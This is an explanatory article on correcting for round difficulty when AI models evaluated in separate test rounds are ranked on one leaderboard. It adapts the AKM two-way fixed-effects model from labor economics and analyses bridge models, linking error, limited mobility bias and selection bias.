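# Sparse bridging bias when AI models are ranked across different evaluation rounds

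## How models tested in different rounds are put in one ranking

An AI evaluation scores an AI model on a set of items, which can be questions, tasks or attacks. Many evaluations run in rounds, which are separate occasions of testing, each with its own items and its own set of models. A leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, often covers many rounds, while most of the models on it took part in only one. To rank them all together, analysts have to separate how good each model is from how easy its round was. When the rounds share no items, the evidence for that separation comes from bridge models, the models that took part in more than one round. Sparse bridging means that few bridge models join two rounds. Labor economists have faced the same problem since the 1990s. They wanted to separate what a worker can earn anywhere from what a particular firm pays, and the evidence came from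 workers who change jobs.

In an invented example of the problem, two rounds tested five models each, and model E took part in both. Each score is the percentage of tasks the model solved.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Raw average | Rank on raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | – | 62 | 4 |
| B | 55 | – | 55 | 7 |
| C | 50 | – | 50 | 8 |
| D | 45 | – | 45 | 9 |
| E | 48 | 70 | 59 | 6 |
| F | – | 78 | 78 | 1 |
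| G | – | 74 | 74 | 2 |
| H | – | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| I | – | 60 | 60 | 5 |

H has a higher raw average than A, even though A beat every other model in its round by at least 7 points and H came fourth out of five in its own. E solved 48% of the tasks in round 1 and 70% in round 2, so round 2 was easier, by about 22 points if luck played no part. A raw average therefore depends on both a model's ability and how easy its round was.

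Subtracting each round's average from its scores makes the rounds comparable only if the two fields were equally strong. Here the round averages are 52 and 69.6, a gap of 17.6 points, but E scored 22 points higher in round 2, which means that the field in round 2 was 4.4 points weaker. On real leaderboards the error usually runs the other way, because developers keep releasing better models and later rounds have stronger fields. Subtracting the averages would then attribute the models' improvement to an easier test.

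### Why rounds share so few models

This matters because testers can't give every new model the old items, which become less useful over time. A forecasting question is useless once the event has happened, so ForecastBench, a forecasting leaderboard, needs new questions each round. Developers patch attacks once they know about them, so a safety round that reused old attacks would mostly measure how well developers had patched them.

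Published questions also leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from August 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it increasingly contaminated and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, but because models were approaching the ceiling of the older tests, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI later reported that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has also replaced tests. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists nine evaluations in the company's current index and fourteen as legacy.

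Many old models can't be tested in new rounds because developers or leaderboard operators have withdrawn them. If they could be, new items alone would not harm the ranking. On the site Chatbot Arena, users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 47 models that the site publicly listed as retired, and another 205 that it had almost stopped showing to users, without announcing the change. One of the site's stated reasons for retiring a model, after 3,000 votes, was that the same series had two newer models. Such a rule removes the models that could best connect old results with new ones.

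Retesting also costs money. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), which tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), spent about $40,000 on running nine models through nine benchmarks. Those were single runs. Eight repetitions of each would bring the bill to roughly $320,000, by the estimate in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and one pass of one leading model through one of the benchmarks, GAIA, can cost $2,829. By April 2026 the project had paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability. The data have gaps accordingly. When Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed this leaderboard, it covered 54 models, and only nine of them had results on all nine benchmarks. (The benchmarks play the part of rounds here, since each has its own tasks and its own set of models.)

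### The two-way fixed-effects model

The standard way to separate ability from difficulty is a regression, the two-way fixed-effects model. It treats each score as a sum:

y(m, r) = α(m) + ψ(r) + ε(m, r)

Here y(m, r) is the score of AI model m in round r. The model effect α(m) is the part of the score that stays the same across rounds, which is the model's ability or safety after the analyst has removed the difficulty of the round. The round effect ψ(r) is the amount by which round r raises or lowers every model's score, so an easy round has a high ψ. The error ε(m, r) is the remainder, which comes from luck in which items came up, randomness in the model's answers, and grading mistakes. It also includes any model-by-round interaction, where a model does better or worse in one round than expected from its ability and the round's difficulty.

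"Two-way" refers to the two sets of effects, one for models and one for rounds. "Fixed effects" means that each model and each round gets its own number, with no assumption about how those numbers are distributed or correlated. The method can therefore still be used when strong models are concentrated in hard rounds.

Two other assumptions do matter. The first is additivity, which means that an easy round raises every model's score by the same amount. This can't hold for percentages near 0 or 100, so analysts often convert scores to another scale first. Hardy and colleagues, for instance, use the logarithm of the odds that a model solves a task. The second is exogenous mobility, which means that the choice of which models to retest is unrelated to the errors in the scores. If an operator retests only the models that got lucky in the first round, their scores will tend to drop in the second,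 which will make that round look harder than it was.

Fitting the regression means choosing the α's and ψ's that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Only differences between effects have a meaning, since adding 10 to every α and subtracting 10 from every ψ leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The analyst therefore fixes one value, say ψ(1) = 0. The comparison of A with F then takes three lines:

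- Bridge model E gives the round effect: ψ(2) = 70 − 48 = 22.
- F's score in round 2 gives its model effect: α(F) = 78 − 22 = 56.
- A's score in round 1 gives its model effect: α(A) = 62 − 0 = 62.

So A is 6 points ahead of F, although its raw score was 16 points lower. Comparing both with E alone gives the same gap, because A beat E by 14 points and F beat E by 8. The full order becomes A (62), F (56), B (55), G (52), C (50), E (48), D (45), H (44) and I (38), with H dropping from third place to eighth.

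This correction depends entirely on E's scores. If bad luck had lowered E's round 2 score from 70 to 62, the round effect would be 14, and F, G, H and I would each gain 8 points with no change in their own results. F's corrected score would then be 64, which would put it ahead of A.

With many rounds, the arithmetic is longer but no more difficult. The economists Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, describe a "zigzag" routine that needs only averages. Applied to a leaderboard, the routine starts with a guess at the round effects and subtracts them from the scores. It then averages each model's adjusted scores to estimate that model's effect. Next, it subtracts the model effects from the original scores and averages the results within each round to get better estimates of the round effects. It repeats these steps until the estimates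 barely change.

### The graph and its connected sets

Whether a comparison is possible at all depends only on who took part in what. That information makes a graph, with a point for each model and each round and a line wherever a model took part in a round. For the example it looks like this:

```
A   B   C   D             F   G   H   I
 \   \ /   /               \   \ /   /
   Round 1 ------- E ------- Round 2
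```

The calculation above followed a path through this graph, from A to round 1, to E, to round 2, to F. Longer chains work the same way. If no model took part in both rounds 1 and 3, but some took part in rounds 1 and 2 and others in rounds 2 and 3, the analyst adds the two differences, which also adds their errors. A connected set is a group of models and rounds joined by an unbroken chain of shared tests, and is the largest group within which effects can be compared.

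Suppose a third round tests only two models, J and K, that took part in no other round, and J scores 90. J may be the best model of all, or a weak one in a very easy round. The data fit both explanations equally well, because raising ψ(3) by 30 points and lowering α(J) and α(K) by 30 leaves every predicted score unchanged. More tasks in round 3 would measure the gap between J and K more precisely but would not help compare J with A.

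A Bayesian analysis can hide a missing connection. It starts from a prior assumption about how the effects are spread, so it will report a value for J against A even when no chain joins them, and that value comes from the prior. Hardy and colleagues say of their own method that such assumptions stabilize a weak comparison but provide no evidence for a disconnected one. Their leaderboard forms a single connected set, but parts of it are only weakly connected. Removing one benchmark, AssistantBench, disconnects a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) that another benchmark relies on.

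Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz (2002), in *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data*, gave a simple procedure for finding connected sets in employment records. Applied to a leaderboard, it starts with any round, adds every model that took part in it, then adds every other round those models took part in, and repeats until it finds no new models or rounds. These form one connected set, and the procedure starts again from any round left over. They also proved that the number of effects the data can determine is the number of workers plus the number of firms, minus the number of connected sets. In the example, that is 9 + 2 − 1 = 10.

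There are also exactly ten scores, so the regression would fit them perfectly whatever their values, and its zero errors are not evidence of accuracy. With one bridge model, there is only one path between the rounds, so the analyst has nothing to check the estimated round effect against. If D had also taken part in round 2, the graph would contain a loop and the analyst would have two estimates of the round effect. The difference between them would give a first idea of the size of the errors.

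Leaderboards built on head-to-head votes, such as Chatbot Arena, have a stricter requirement. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference in strength between two AI models into a probability that one beats the other. For every way of splitting the AI models into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other, or the estimates go to infinity. A chain of matches doesn't guarantee this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation with seven models of known strength and 2,000 matches. The ranking matched the true order when every pair could meet, but four of the seven models were misplaced when the pairings were restricted. This is one example constructed to make the point, and it doesn't show how often real leaderboards go wrong in this way.

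### Where the method comes from

The two-way model became a standard tool in economics through Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, and economists call it the AKM model after them. They followed more than a million French workers across more than 500,000 firms. A firm with high average pay may be generous, or it may employ people who would earn well anywhere, and the average alone can't settle which. The wages of people who move between firms can. Kline (2024), in *Firm Wage Effects*, describes the worker effect as the portable part of pay and the firm effect as the part that a worker enjoys only while at that firm. The translation to leaderboards is direct:

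| Employment records | AI leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Worker | AI model |
| Firm | Round |
| Logarithm of pay | Score |
| Worker effect, α | Model effect, α |
| Firm effect, ψ | Round effect, ψ |
| Worker who changes jobs | Bridge model |

The method's 1999 results were approximate because the computers used could not solve so large a regression exactly. In 2002, Abowd and colleagues published the exact solution. For France, the exact firm effects had a correlation of only 0.184 with the approximate ones, and the correlation between worker effects and firm effects changed from slightly positive to −0.283.

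They also found that the French data split into 141,552 connected sets. The largest held 974,985 of the 1,166,305 workers, and the next largest held 31 workers at a single firm. Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, found a similar pattern in Austria, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the United States. In each country, the largest connected set held fewer than half of the firms but at least 93% of the workers. Economists can usually drop the other sets because they consist mostly of very small firms. But on a leaderboard with four or five rounds, dropping one disconnected round may remove a quarter of the models.

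A larger difference lies in what people want from the estimates. The most popular use of the AKM model, according to the users' guide by Bonhomme and colleagues, is to divide up the variance of pay, after allowing for things like experience:

Var(y) = Var(α) + Var(ψ) + 2 Cov(α, ψ) + Var(ε)

The terms measure how much of the inequality in pay comes from differences between workers, from differences between firms, from well-paid workers gathering in well-paying firms, and from everything else. Economists rarely ask about a particular firm, but leaderboard readers want to know whether A is better than F, and to them the round effects are a nuisance to remove. Even economists disagree about how to get from estimated effects to a ranking. Kline argues that ranking all firms requires assumptions beyond those needed to make sense of individual job moves. Economists' corrections are mostly meant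 for the variances. An analyst can estimate the typical size of the errors in the round effects, subtract their contribution from Var(ψ), and still not know whether F belongs above A.

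## How much error a thin link adds to a comparison

In the two-round example, A's corrected score was 62 and F's was 56, but chance affected both scores. Whether A's 6-point lead is meaningful depends on its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. The standard error is larger when two models come from different rounds than from the same round.

### The variance of a gap between two models

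Suppose the errors in the scores are independent and have the same variance, s². If two models took part in the same round, the round effect cancels out of the gap between their scores. Only the two errors remain, so the gap has a variance of 2s².

For A and F, the analyst also has to remove the difference between the rounds:

estimated gap = [y(A, 1) − y(F, 2)] + estimated [ψ(2) − ψ(1)]

In the example this was (62 − 78) + 22 = 6. The first part again has variance 2s². For the second part, each bridge model supplies one estimate of the round difference, namely its score in round 2 minus its score in round 1, and each of these estimates has variance 2s². The regression averages the estimates from the b bridge models, which brings their variance down to 2s²/b. The two parts involve different models, so their errors are independent and the variances add:

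variance across two rounds = 2s² + 2s²/b

A single bridge model thus doubles the variance. If R rounds form a chain, with b different bridge models at each join, the analyst has to add up R − 1 round differences, each with its own error:

variance across R rounds = 2s² + 2s²(R − 1)/b

The table shows the results for s = 3 points, about the sampling error for a model with an even chance of solving each of 280 independent tasks.

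| Comparison | Variance | Standard error | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same round | 18 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Two rounds, one bridge model | 36 | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| Two rounds, four bridge models | 22.5 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Four rounds, one bridge model per join | 72 | 8.5 | 16.6 |

The last column shows 1.96 standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two equally good models would show a larger gap than this only 5% of the time. A's 6-point lead over F is one standard error, and two equally good models would be at least that far apart by chance about a third of the time.

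The first few extra bridge models reduce the standard error most. It is 6.0 with one bridge model, 5.2 with two, 4.7 with four, and 4.4 with ten. Adding more cannot bring it below 4.2, the standard error of a comparison within one round.

The chain formula assumes different bridge models at each join. If E had taken part in all four rounds and were the only link between them, its two middle scores would cancel out, and the standard error would be 6.0 instead of 8.5. Bridge models also have smaller errors because they have more scores. If two models both took part in both rounds, the difference between them has a variance of only s², which gives a standard error of 3.0. So one leaderboard can contain comparisons of very different precision, even if every round has the same number of items.

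Real leaderboards have more complex connections than a single chain. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (2011), a work on the design of experiments, shows how to calculate such variances from electrical resistance. If each line in a leaderboard's graph of models and rounds is treated as a resistor of size s², the resistance between two models is the variance of the gap between them. Resistors in a row add up, so long chains increase the variance, while parallel routes reduce it.

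Suppose one bridge model joins rounds 1 and 3 directly, and a detour joins them through round 2, with one bridge model at each of its two joins. The direct route has a resistance of 2s² and the detour 4s². Adding the detour to the direct route lowers the resistance to 4s²/3 and the standard error of a comparison between the rounds from 6.0 to 5.5. The regression gives the direct route twice the weight of the detour. Huang, Lamadon and colleagues (2026), in *Do Firm Effects Add Up?*, proved a general result of this kind for wages. After an adjustment for the wage growth of people who stay in their jobs, the gap between any two firm effects is a weighted average of the total wage changes along chains of job moves. The weights are positive and sum to one.

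### An error that a whole cohort shares

An unlucky score for E moves F, G, H and I together, so all sixteen of their comparisons with A, B, C and D shift in the same direction.

With one bridge model, the standard error of the round difference is 4.2 points, which can have a large effect on ranks. G came fourth in the corrected order, but it would have come third if E had scored 4.2 points lower in round 2, and sixth if E had scored 4.2 points higher.

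Adding more models that took part in only one round doesn't reduce the error from the link. If the average score of n models that took part only in round 1 is compared with that of n models that took part only in round 2, the variance of the difference is 2s²/n + 2s²/b, where b is the number of bridge models. With 100 models on each side and one bridge model, the standard error is 4.3 points, almost all of it from the link. A claim that this year's models are safer than last year's can therefore rest on one model's two scores, even if the leaderboard lists hundreds of models.

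If each model's error bar covers only the error in its own score, 3 points here, a reader who combines the bars for A and F will get a standard error of 4.2 instead of 6.0, because the bars leave out the link error. Including the link error can overstate the uncertainty between models in the same round. With round 1 as the baseline, F and G each have a standard error of 5.2, and a reader who treats their errors as independent will get 7.3 for the gap between them. The correct figure is 4.2, because F and G share the same link error and it cancels. The choice of baseline is also arbitrary, and with round 2 as the baseline, A and B would have the longer bars instead of F and G.

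Economists have the same problem with published firm effects. Kline (2025) points out in *Branching Fixed Effects* that research teams almost always release these estimates without standard errors. Other researchers then often treat the errors as independent, which can severely bias their own standard errors. Publishing the covariances, which measure how the errors in each pair of estimates move together, would fix this. But the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of effects, so publishing them is typically infeasible beyond a few thousand effects. A leaderboard with 100 models would need only 5,050 variances and covariances, which fit in a small file.

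In international school tests, the link between rounds counts as a separate source of error. These tests connect their rounds mainly through shared questions rather than shared test-takers. TIMSS (mathematics and science) and PIRLS (reading) are each designed to share 60% of their items with the next assessment, according to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, which notes that linking error matters only for comparisons between assessments. For PISA, *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024) divides the uncertainty in a country's trend into sampling error and linking error, and PISA regularly reports both. The OECD, which runs PISA, includes the linking error when it tests whether a change is statistically significant.

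### Why one bridge model gives no warning

The perfect fit in the two-round example follows from counting the scores and the quantities to estimate. If n models took part once and b models took part twice, there are n + 2b scores. The regression has to estimate n + b model effects and one round difference, or n + b + 1 quantities. That leaves b − 1 residual degrees of freedom, the number of scores left over to check the fit. This number doesn't depend on n because each model that took part once adds one score and one effect to estimate. With only one bridge model, there are therefore no scores left over to check the fit, even if the leaderboard has 500 models.

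Two bridge models leave one degree of freedom for estimating s. Suppose D had also taken part in round 2 and scored 63. D would have gained 18 points between the rounds and E 22, so the estimated round difference would be 20. The 4-point difference between their gains would give an estimate of 2 points for s and a standard error of 2 points for the round difference.

That precision is misleading because an estimate of s from two models is very unreliable. The usual correction, Student's t-distribution, replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 12.7, which widens the 95% interval for the round difference to about −5 to 45. With four bridge models, the multiplier is 3.2. An analyst who wants to estimate the size of the errors from the data needs several bridge models at each join, even if one or two would be enough to compute a ranking.

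Leverage measures the same problem for a single observation, as the share of the observation's error that the fitted value reproduces. At a leverage of 1, the regression fits the observation exactly. Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, treat each worker's change in pay between two periods as one observation. Its leverage is below 1 only if some other chain of moves connects the worker's old and new firms. If the shortest such chain has k moves, the leverage is at most k/(k + 1). When a single bridge model connects two rounds of a leaderboard, its change in score has a leverage of 1. A second bridge model between the same rounds lowers that to 1/2.

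In larger graphs too, the differences can be checked only where links form a loop. Those around a loop should add up to zero apart from random error, which Kline describes as the fundamental restriction of the AKM model. Kline also proposes splitting the data into parts that each connect all the firms, so that each part gives independent estimates. In records from Veneto, Italy, many firms are connected to the rest by a single worker's move, and even two such parts are possible for only 29% of the firms in the largest connected set.

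Where loops exist, the check can fail. Huang and colleagues ran it on wages in Veneto for 1999 and 2001 and found that chains between the same two firms gave significantly different answers. One possible reason is that, on average, 90.3% of the weight in a comparison fell on chains that ran through at least one firm outside both firms' industries. They also show that the plots economists commonly use to check the wage model can hide violations of any size. A leaderboard without loops could have the same fault, but no one could detect it from the scores.

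### Errors that more items cannot reduce

So far s² has been a single number, but it has two parts that behave differently:

s² = v/n + τ²

Here n is now the number of items in a round, and v is the variance each item contributes. This part is sampling error, which shrinks as the round gets longer. The other part, τ², is the variance of the model-by-round interaction. For example, round 2 might contain many tasks in a programming language that E handles unusually well. Doubling the number of such tasks would measure E's advantage in that round more precisely but would not remove it.

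Suppose that, of the 9 squared points in s², sampling error contributes 5 and interaction 4. The standard error of a comparison across two rounds is then:

| Rounds | One bridge model | Four bridge models |
|---|---|---|
| Original number of items | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Four times as many items | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited items | 4.0 | 3.2 |

With one bridge model, extra testing can't reduce the standard error below 4 points. Error bars that an analyst calculates from the number of items include only v/n, so they shrink toward zero as items are added. The analyst can't use the scores to correct these error bars unless there are several bridge models. In that case, subtracting the variance expected from sampling error alone from the observed variance of the bridge models' gains gives an estimate of 2τ².

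Adding bridge models averages out the interaction only if it is independent from one bridge model to the next. Sakamoto's preliminary paper *Network Robust Inference for Fixed-Effect Regressions* (2025) studies what happens when it isn't. If something such as a new technology affects everyone who moves into or out of a firm, part of the error in that firm's estimated effect remains however many movers there are. Similarly, if testers had developed a leaderboard round's attacks against the older models, all the bridge models would do badly together, and adding more would not correct the systematic error in the link.

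### Connected, but too weakly

A leaderboard can have many bridge models overall but few that link one group of rounds to another. Suppose an evaluation ran three rounds in each of two years. Every pair of rounds within a year shared eight bridge models, but only one model connected the two years. Each bridge model took part in exactly two rounds.

```
Round 1 ===== Round 2          Round 5 ===== Round 6
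     \\       //                    \\       //
       Round 3 ----------------------- Round 4
```

This leaderboard has 49 bridge models and 44 residual degrees of freedom, but none of the 44 can be used to check the join between the years, because no loop passes through it. The overall fit may therefore look well tested when the join has not been tested.

Jochmans and Weidner (2019), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, worked out how the shape of such a graph determines the errors. Applied to a leaderboard, their method first reduces the graph to rounds alone. A model that took part in two rounds adds 1/2 to the weight of the link between them, and a model that took part in k rounds adds 1/k to the link between each pair. The weights go into a table called the Laplacian matrix. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of a round's links, known as its degree, and each other entry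 is minus the weight of the link between two rounds:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 8 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | −4 | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | −4 | −4 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 8.5 | −4 | −4 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 8 | −4 |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 8 |

If the errors are independent and equally large, the variances and covariances of the round effects are s² times a generalized inverse of this matrix. (The matrix has no ordinary inverse because every row sums to zero.) For two rounds with b bridge models, this gives the same 2s²/b as before.

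With s = 3, the estimated difference between a model that took part only in round 1 and one that took part only in round 2 has a standard error of 4.4 points. For rounds 1 and 6, the standard error is 6.2 points. Adding 48 more bridge models within the two years would lower this only to 6.1, while adding one more between rounds 3 and 4 would lower it to 5.5.

Jochmans and Weidner measure how well connected a graph is by rescaling its Laplacian by the degrees and taking the eigenvalues, which then lie between 0 and 2. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected sets. In a connected graph, a smaller value of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, λ₂, means the graph is closer to splitting into separate sets. In the example, λ₂ is 0.039, and it would be 0.20 if eight models linked rounds 3 and 4.

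λ₂ is closely related to a more intuitive measure, the Cheeger constant C. For every way of splitting the rounds into two groups, divide the weight of the links between the groups by the total degree of the group where that total is smaller. C is the lowest value that any split gives. Here the split between the years gives 0.5/24.5, or about 0.02. λ₂ is never more than 2C and never less than C²/2.

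λ₂ also limits how large the errors can be. For two rounds i and j that have no direct link and no neighbor in common, the bounds in the supplement by Jochmans and Weidner reduce to:

s²(1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ) ≤ variance ≤ s²(1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ) + (s²/λ₂)(1/(dᵢhᵢ) + 1/(dⱼhⱼ))

Here d is a round's degree, and h is an average that is higher when the round's neighbors are well connected. The lower bound depends only on each round's own link count. The upper bound grows as λ₂ approaches zero. For rounds 1 and 6, the bounds are 0.25s² and 3.4s², and the exact variance of their difference is 2.3s². An analyst who counted only each round's own links would therefore understate the variance by a factor of nine.

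λ₂ detects bottlenecks and does not measure the amount of data. In a star-shaped graph, where one central point has a single link to each of the others, λ₂ is 1 however many points there are, although each outer point hangs on one link. Adding a ring of links around the outside of a large star lowers λ₂ to about 1/3, even though the extra data make the estimates more precise. Bonhomme and colleagues warn that it is difficult to know how the number of movers or the connectivity of a network will affect the noise in a particular result. But a leaderboard has few enough rounds that an analyst can calculate the variance of every comparison directly.

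Weak connections like this also occur in real data. Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten studied older workers in Veneto, keeping only firms that stayed connected after any two observations were removed. Even so, a bottleneck separated 51 firms, with 9.5% of employment, from most of the others. Their theory shows that the imprecise quantity in such a case is the difference between the average firm effects on the two sides, which is the same kind of error as the cohort error, but between two groups of firms.

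Jochmans and Weidner studied 11,945 elementary school teachers in North Carolina, linked by students who had been taught by more than one of them. λ₂ was only 0.0039, and the true variance of a teacher's estimated effect was on average about 2.5 times the value given by the simple formula, which is based on the teacher's own links. In a graph of 365 British occupations, linked by workers who had changed occupation, λ₂ was 0.33 and the simple formula was only about 3% too low on average.

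The teacher graph was weak partly because few teachers moved between schools. Only comparisons between teachers in different schools depend on those moves, and Jochmans and Weidner caution that more years of data will not automatically make these comparisons more precise. Similarly, more rounds may not help a leaderboard unless some of the new results connect the parts that few models join.

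## When a thin link biases the ranking as well as blurring it

Sparse bridging makes comparisons between rounds imprecise, but it doesn't by itself favor old models or new ones. An estimate is biased if it would be wrong on average over many repetitions. Here a repetition means running the same rounds with the same models, but with fresh items and fresh answers. Writing out the comparison of A with F shows why having few bridge models causes no bias:

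estimated gap = [α(A) − α(F)] + ε(A, 1) − ε(F, 2) + ε(E, 2) − ε(E, 1)

The round effects cancel, leaving the true gap and four errors. If each error averages zero over the repetitions, the estimated gap is right on average. With fifty bridge models instead of one, the last two errors would be averages over fifty models, so they would be smaller, but their mean would still be zero. Kline states the general result for wages, which is that least squares gives an unbiased estimate of every effect if the model's assumptions hold.

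An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. A leaderboard runs each round once, so if E was unlucky in round 2, then F, G, H and I keep their undeserved points until someone tests another bridge model. But a reader who knows only that the link is thin can't tell which round's models it favors. A bias in a known direction needs a further cause, which can be what the analyst does with the estimates, how testers chose the bridge models, changes in those models, or the scale of the scores.

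### Squared effects and limited mobility bias

Analysts often want to know how much the rounds on a leaderboard differ in difficulty. The usual measure is the variance of the round effects, and calculating it means squaring estimates that contain errors. Let D be the true difference between two rounds and u the error in its estimate. The squared estimate is:

(D + u)² = D² + 2Du + u²

The middle term averages zero because u does. The last term can't be negative, and its average is the variance of u, which is 2s²/b with b bridge models:

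average squared estimate = D² + 2s²/b

*Do Firm Effects Drift?* (Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, 2020) gives the same derivation for firm effects. With s = 3 points and one bridge model, the excess is 18, so two equally hard rounds would typically seem to differ by 4.2 points. The bias hardly matters in the two-round example, where the estimated difference is 22. Its square is 484, and subtracting 18 leaves 466, the square of 21.6.

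The excess is 18 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the true effects, as Azkarate-Askasua and Zerecero (2024) point out in *No More Limited Mobility Bias*. It is therefore most misleading when rounds are nearly equal in difficulty. They also give a formula for any quantity that adds up squares and products of estimated effects. If the matrix Q holds the weights of those squares and products, and V holds the variances and covariances of the estimates, then:

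bias = trace(QV)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An analyst who has V can therefore calculate the bias directly.

Adding more rounds doesn't remove the bias. In a chain of four equally hard rounds, with a different bridge model at each join, the estimated round effects would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, compared with 2.1 for two rounds. In their users' guide, Bonhomme and colleagues warn that the bias can be substantial even in data with very many workers and firms.

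The same error also pushes down the covariance between the estimated round effects and model effects. If luck makes round 2 look 5 points too easy, the analyst subtracts 5 points too many from every newcomer to that round. The error in the round effect and the errors in the newcomers' effects therefore have opposite signs.

Economists noticed this problem, called limited mobility bias, in studies of wages. Labor market theories predicted that high-wage workers would gather in high-wage firms, but several studies found the opposite, with correlations of −0.27 in Austria and as low as −0.55 in Norway. Andrews, Gill and colleagues (2006) derived formulas for the effect of estimation error on these correlations in *High wage workers and low wage firms*. When the regression has no other explanatory variables, or only ones unrelated to the worker and firm effects, error raises the estimated variances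 of both effects and lowers their estimated covariance. The published version (2008) showed that the bias is larger when fewer workers change firms. It also noted that the result applies to any two-way fixed-effects model, which includes leaderboards.

For a leaderboard with two rounds, b bridge models and n other models in each round, the biases are simple if each score counts once:

- variance of the round effects: + s²/(2b)
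- covariance of round and model effects: − (s²/2) × [1/b − 1/(n + b)]

In the example, with n = 4 and b = 1, the biases are +4.5 and −3.6, and the estimates are 121 and −24.2. A high round effect means an easy round, so a negative covariance means strong models faced hard rounds. Limited mobility bias pushes the covariance estimate in that direction, so it looks as if testers made the test harder as the models improved.

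This bias affects claims about the leaderboard as a whole, such as what share of the spread in scores comes from differences between rounds. It doesn't change the order of the models, except that it can affect a ranking that uses shrinkage, because the estimated variances determine how far each model's score moves toward the average.

### Why the top model is probably overrated

The unbiasedness result applies to a model that the reader picks before seeing the scores. It fails for the model that comes first, because good luck helps a model to come first. If ten equally able models take the same test and s = 3, the best score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. (The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.)

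A top-ranked model is likely to be overrated by more if it comes from a poorly linked round. Suppose that the analyst knows the difficulty of the old rounds precisely, but only one bridge model, with one score on each side, links a new round to them. The ranking leaves out the bridge model and includes ten old models and ten newcomers, all equally able. The old models' estimates have a standard error of 3 points, while the newcomers' estimates have a standard error of 5.2 points because they also contain the link error. Each group supplies the top model half of the time, but the top model's estimate is about 5 points too high when it is an old model and about 8 points too high when it is a newcomer.

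Suppose there are a hundred old models instead of ten. The newcomers make up 9% of the field, but one of them will come first about 27% of the time. One will also come last about 27% of the time, because the link error is as likely to lower the whole group as to raise it. A reader who looks only at the top of the table will see the cases where the error raised the newcomers.

These figures assume that all the models have equal ability, which maximizes the effect of luck. A model that is truly 20 points better than the rest will almost always rank first. The problem is greatest when many models of similar ability are near the top. Shrinkage reduces the problem by pulling the noisiest estimates furthest toward the average.

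### Retesting the models that did best

Testers who can't afford to retest every model may choose the one that did best. Suppose again that ten equally able models took part in round 1 and that the top scorer becomes the only bridge model. Its scores give this estimate of the round difference:

estimated ψ(2) − ψ(1) = true difference + ε(2) − ε(1)

Here ε(1) and ε(2) are the bridge model's errors in rounds 1 and 2. Because testers chose the model for its high score, ε(1) averages 4.6 points instead of zero. That luck doesn't carry over to the new items, so ε(2) still averages zero. Round 2 will therefore look 4.6 points too hard, and the regression will overestimate every newcomer's score by 4.6 points.

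The error builds up if testers always use the best newcomer in one round as the bridge to the next. By round 4, the newcomers' scores will be almost 14 points too high. The leaderboard would show steady progress of 4.6 points per round even if the new models were no better than the old ones.

Retesting more of the top scorers reduces the bias slowly. The bias is 3.2 points when testers retest the top three of the ten and 2.2 when they retest the top five, and it disappears only when they retest all ten. Adding items also reduces the bias, but if the interaction contributes 4 of the 9 squared points in s², as in the earlier illustration, even unlimited items would still leave a bias of 3.1 points.

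Real differences in ability reduce the bias, because the top scorer then owes more of its position to ability and less to luck. If the models' true abilities have a standard deviation of σ, the average error of the top scorer among ten is:

1.54 × s²/√(σ² + s²)

With σ = 6 and s = 3, this is 2.1 points.

Other ways of selecting bridge models can reverse the bias. If a safety team retests only the models that did worst, those models' first scores will tend to be too low. The next round will then look too easy, and its newcomers will look less safe than they are. The same happens if developers allow a second score to appear only when it is good.

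Choosing which models to retest by their ability does not by itself bias the ranking. The two-way model allows able workers to move to high-paying firms, and it likewise allows testers to retest able models. It excludes cases like the users' guide's example of a worker who leaves a firm because of a temporary drop in pay. Testers can therefore retest the most widely used models, or those that did best on an unrelated benchmark, as long as the choice does not depend on luck in the scores they want to link.

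### Bridge models that change between rounds

The regression assumes that a bridge model has the same ability in both rounds. If its ability changes by c points, the estimated round difference is wrong by c, and every newcomer's effect is wrong by −c. The direction of the error depends on what happened to the bridge model:

| What happened to the bridge model | Round 2 looks | Newcomers look |
|---|---|---|
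| Its developer improved it but kept the name | too easy | too weak |
| It trained on published items that round 2 reuses or resembles | too easy | too weak |
| It had trained on round 1's items before round 1, but not on round 2's | too hard | too strong |
| Its knowledge was out of date by round 2 | too hard | too strong |

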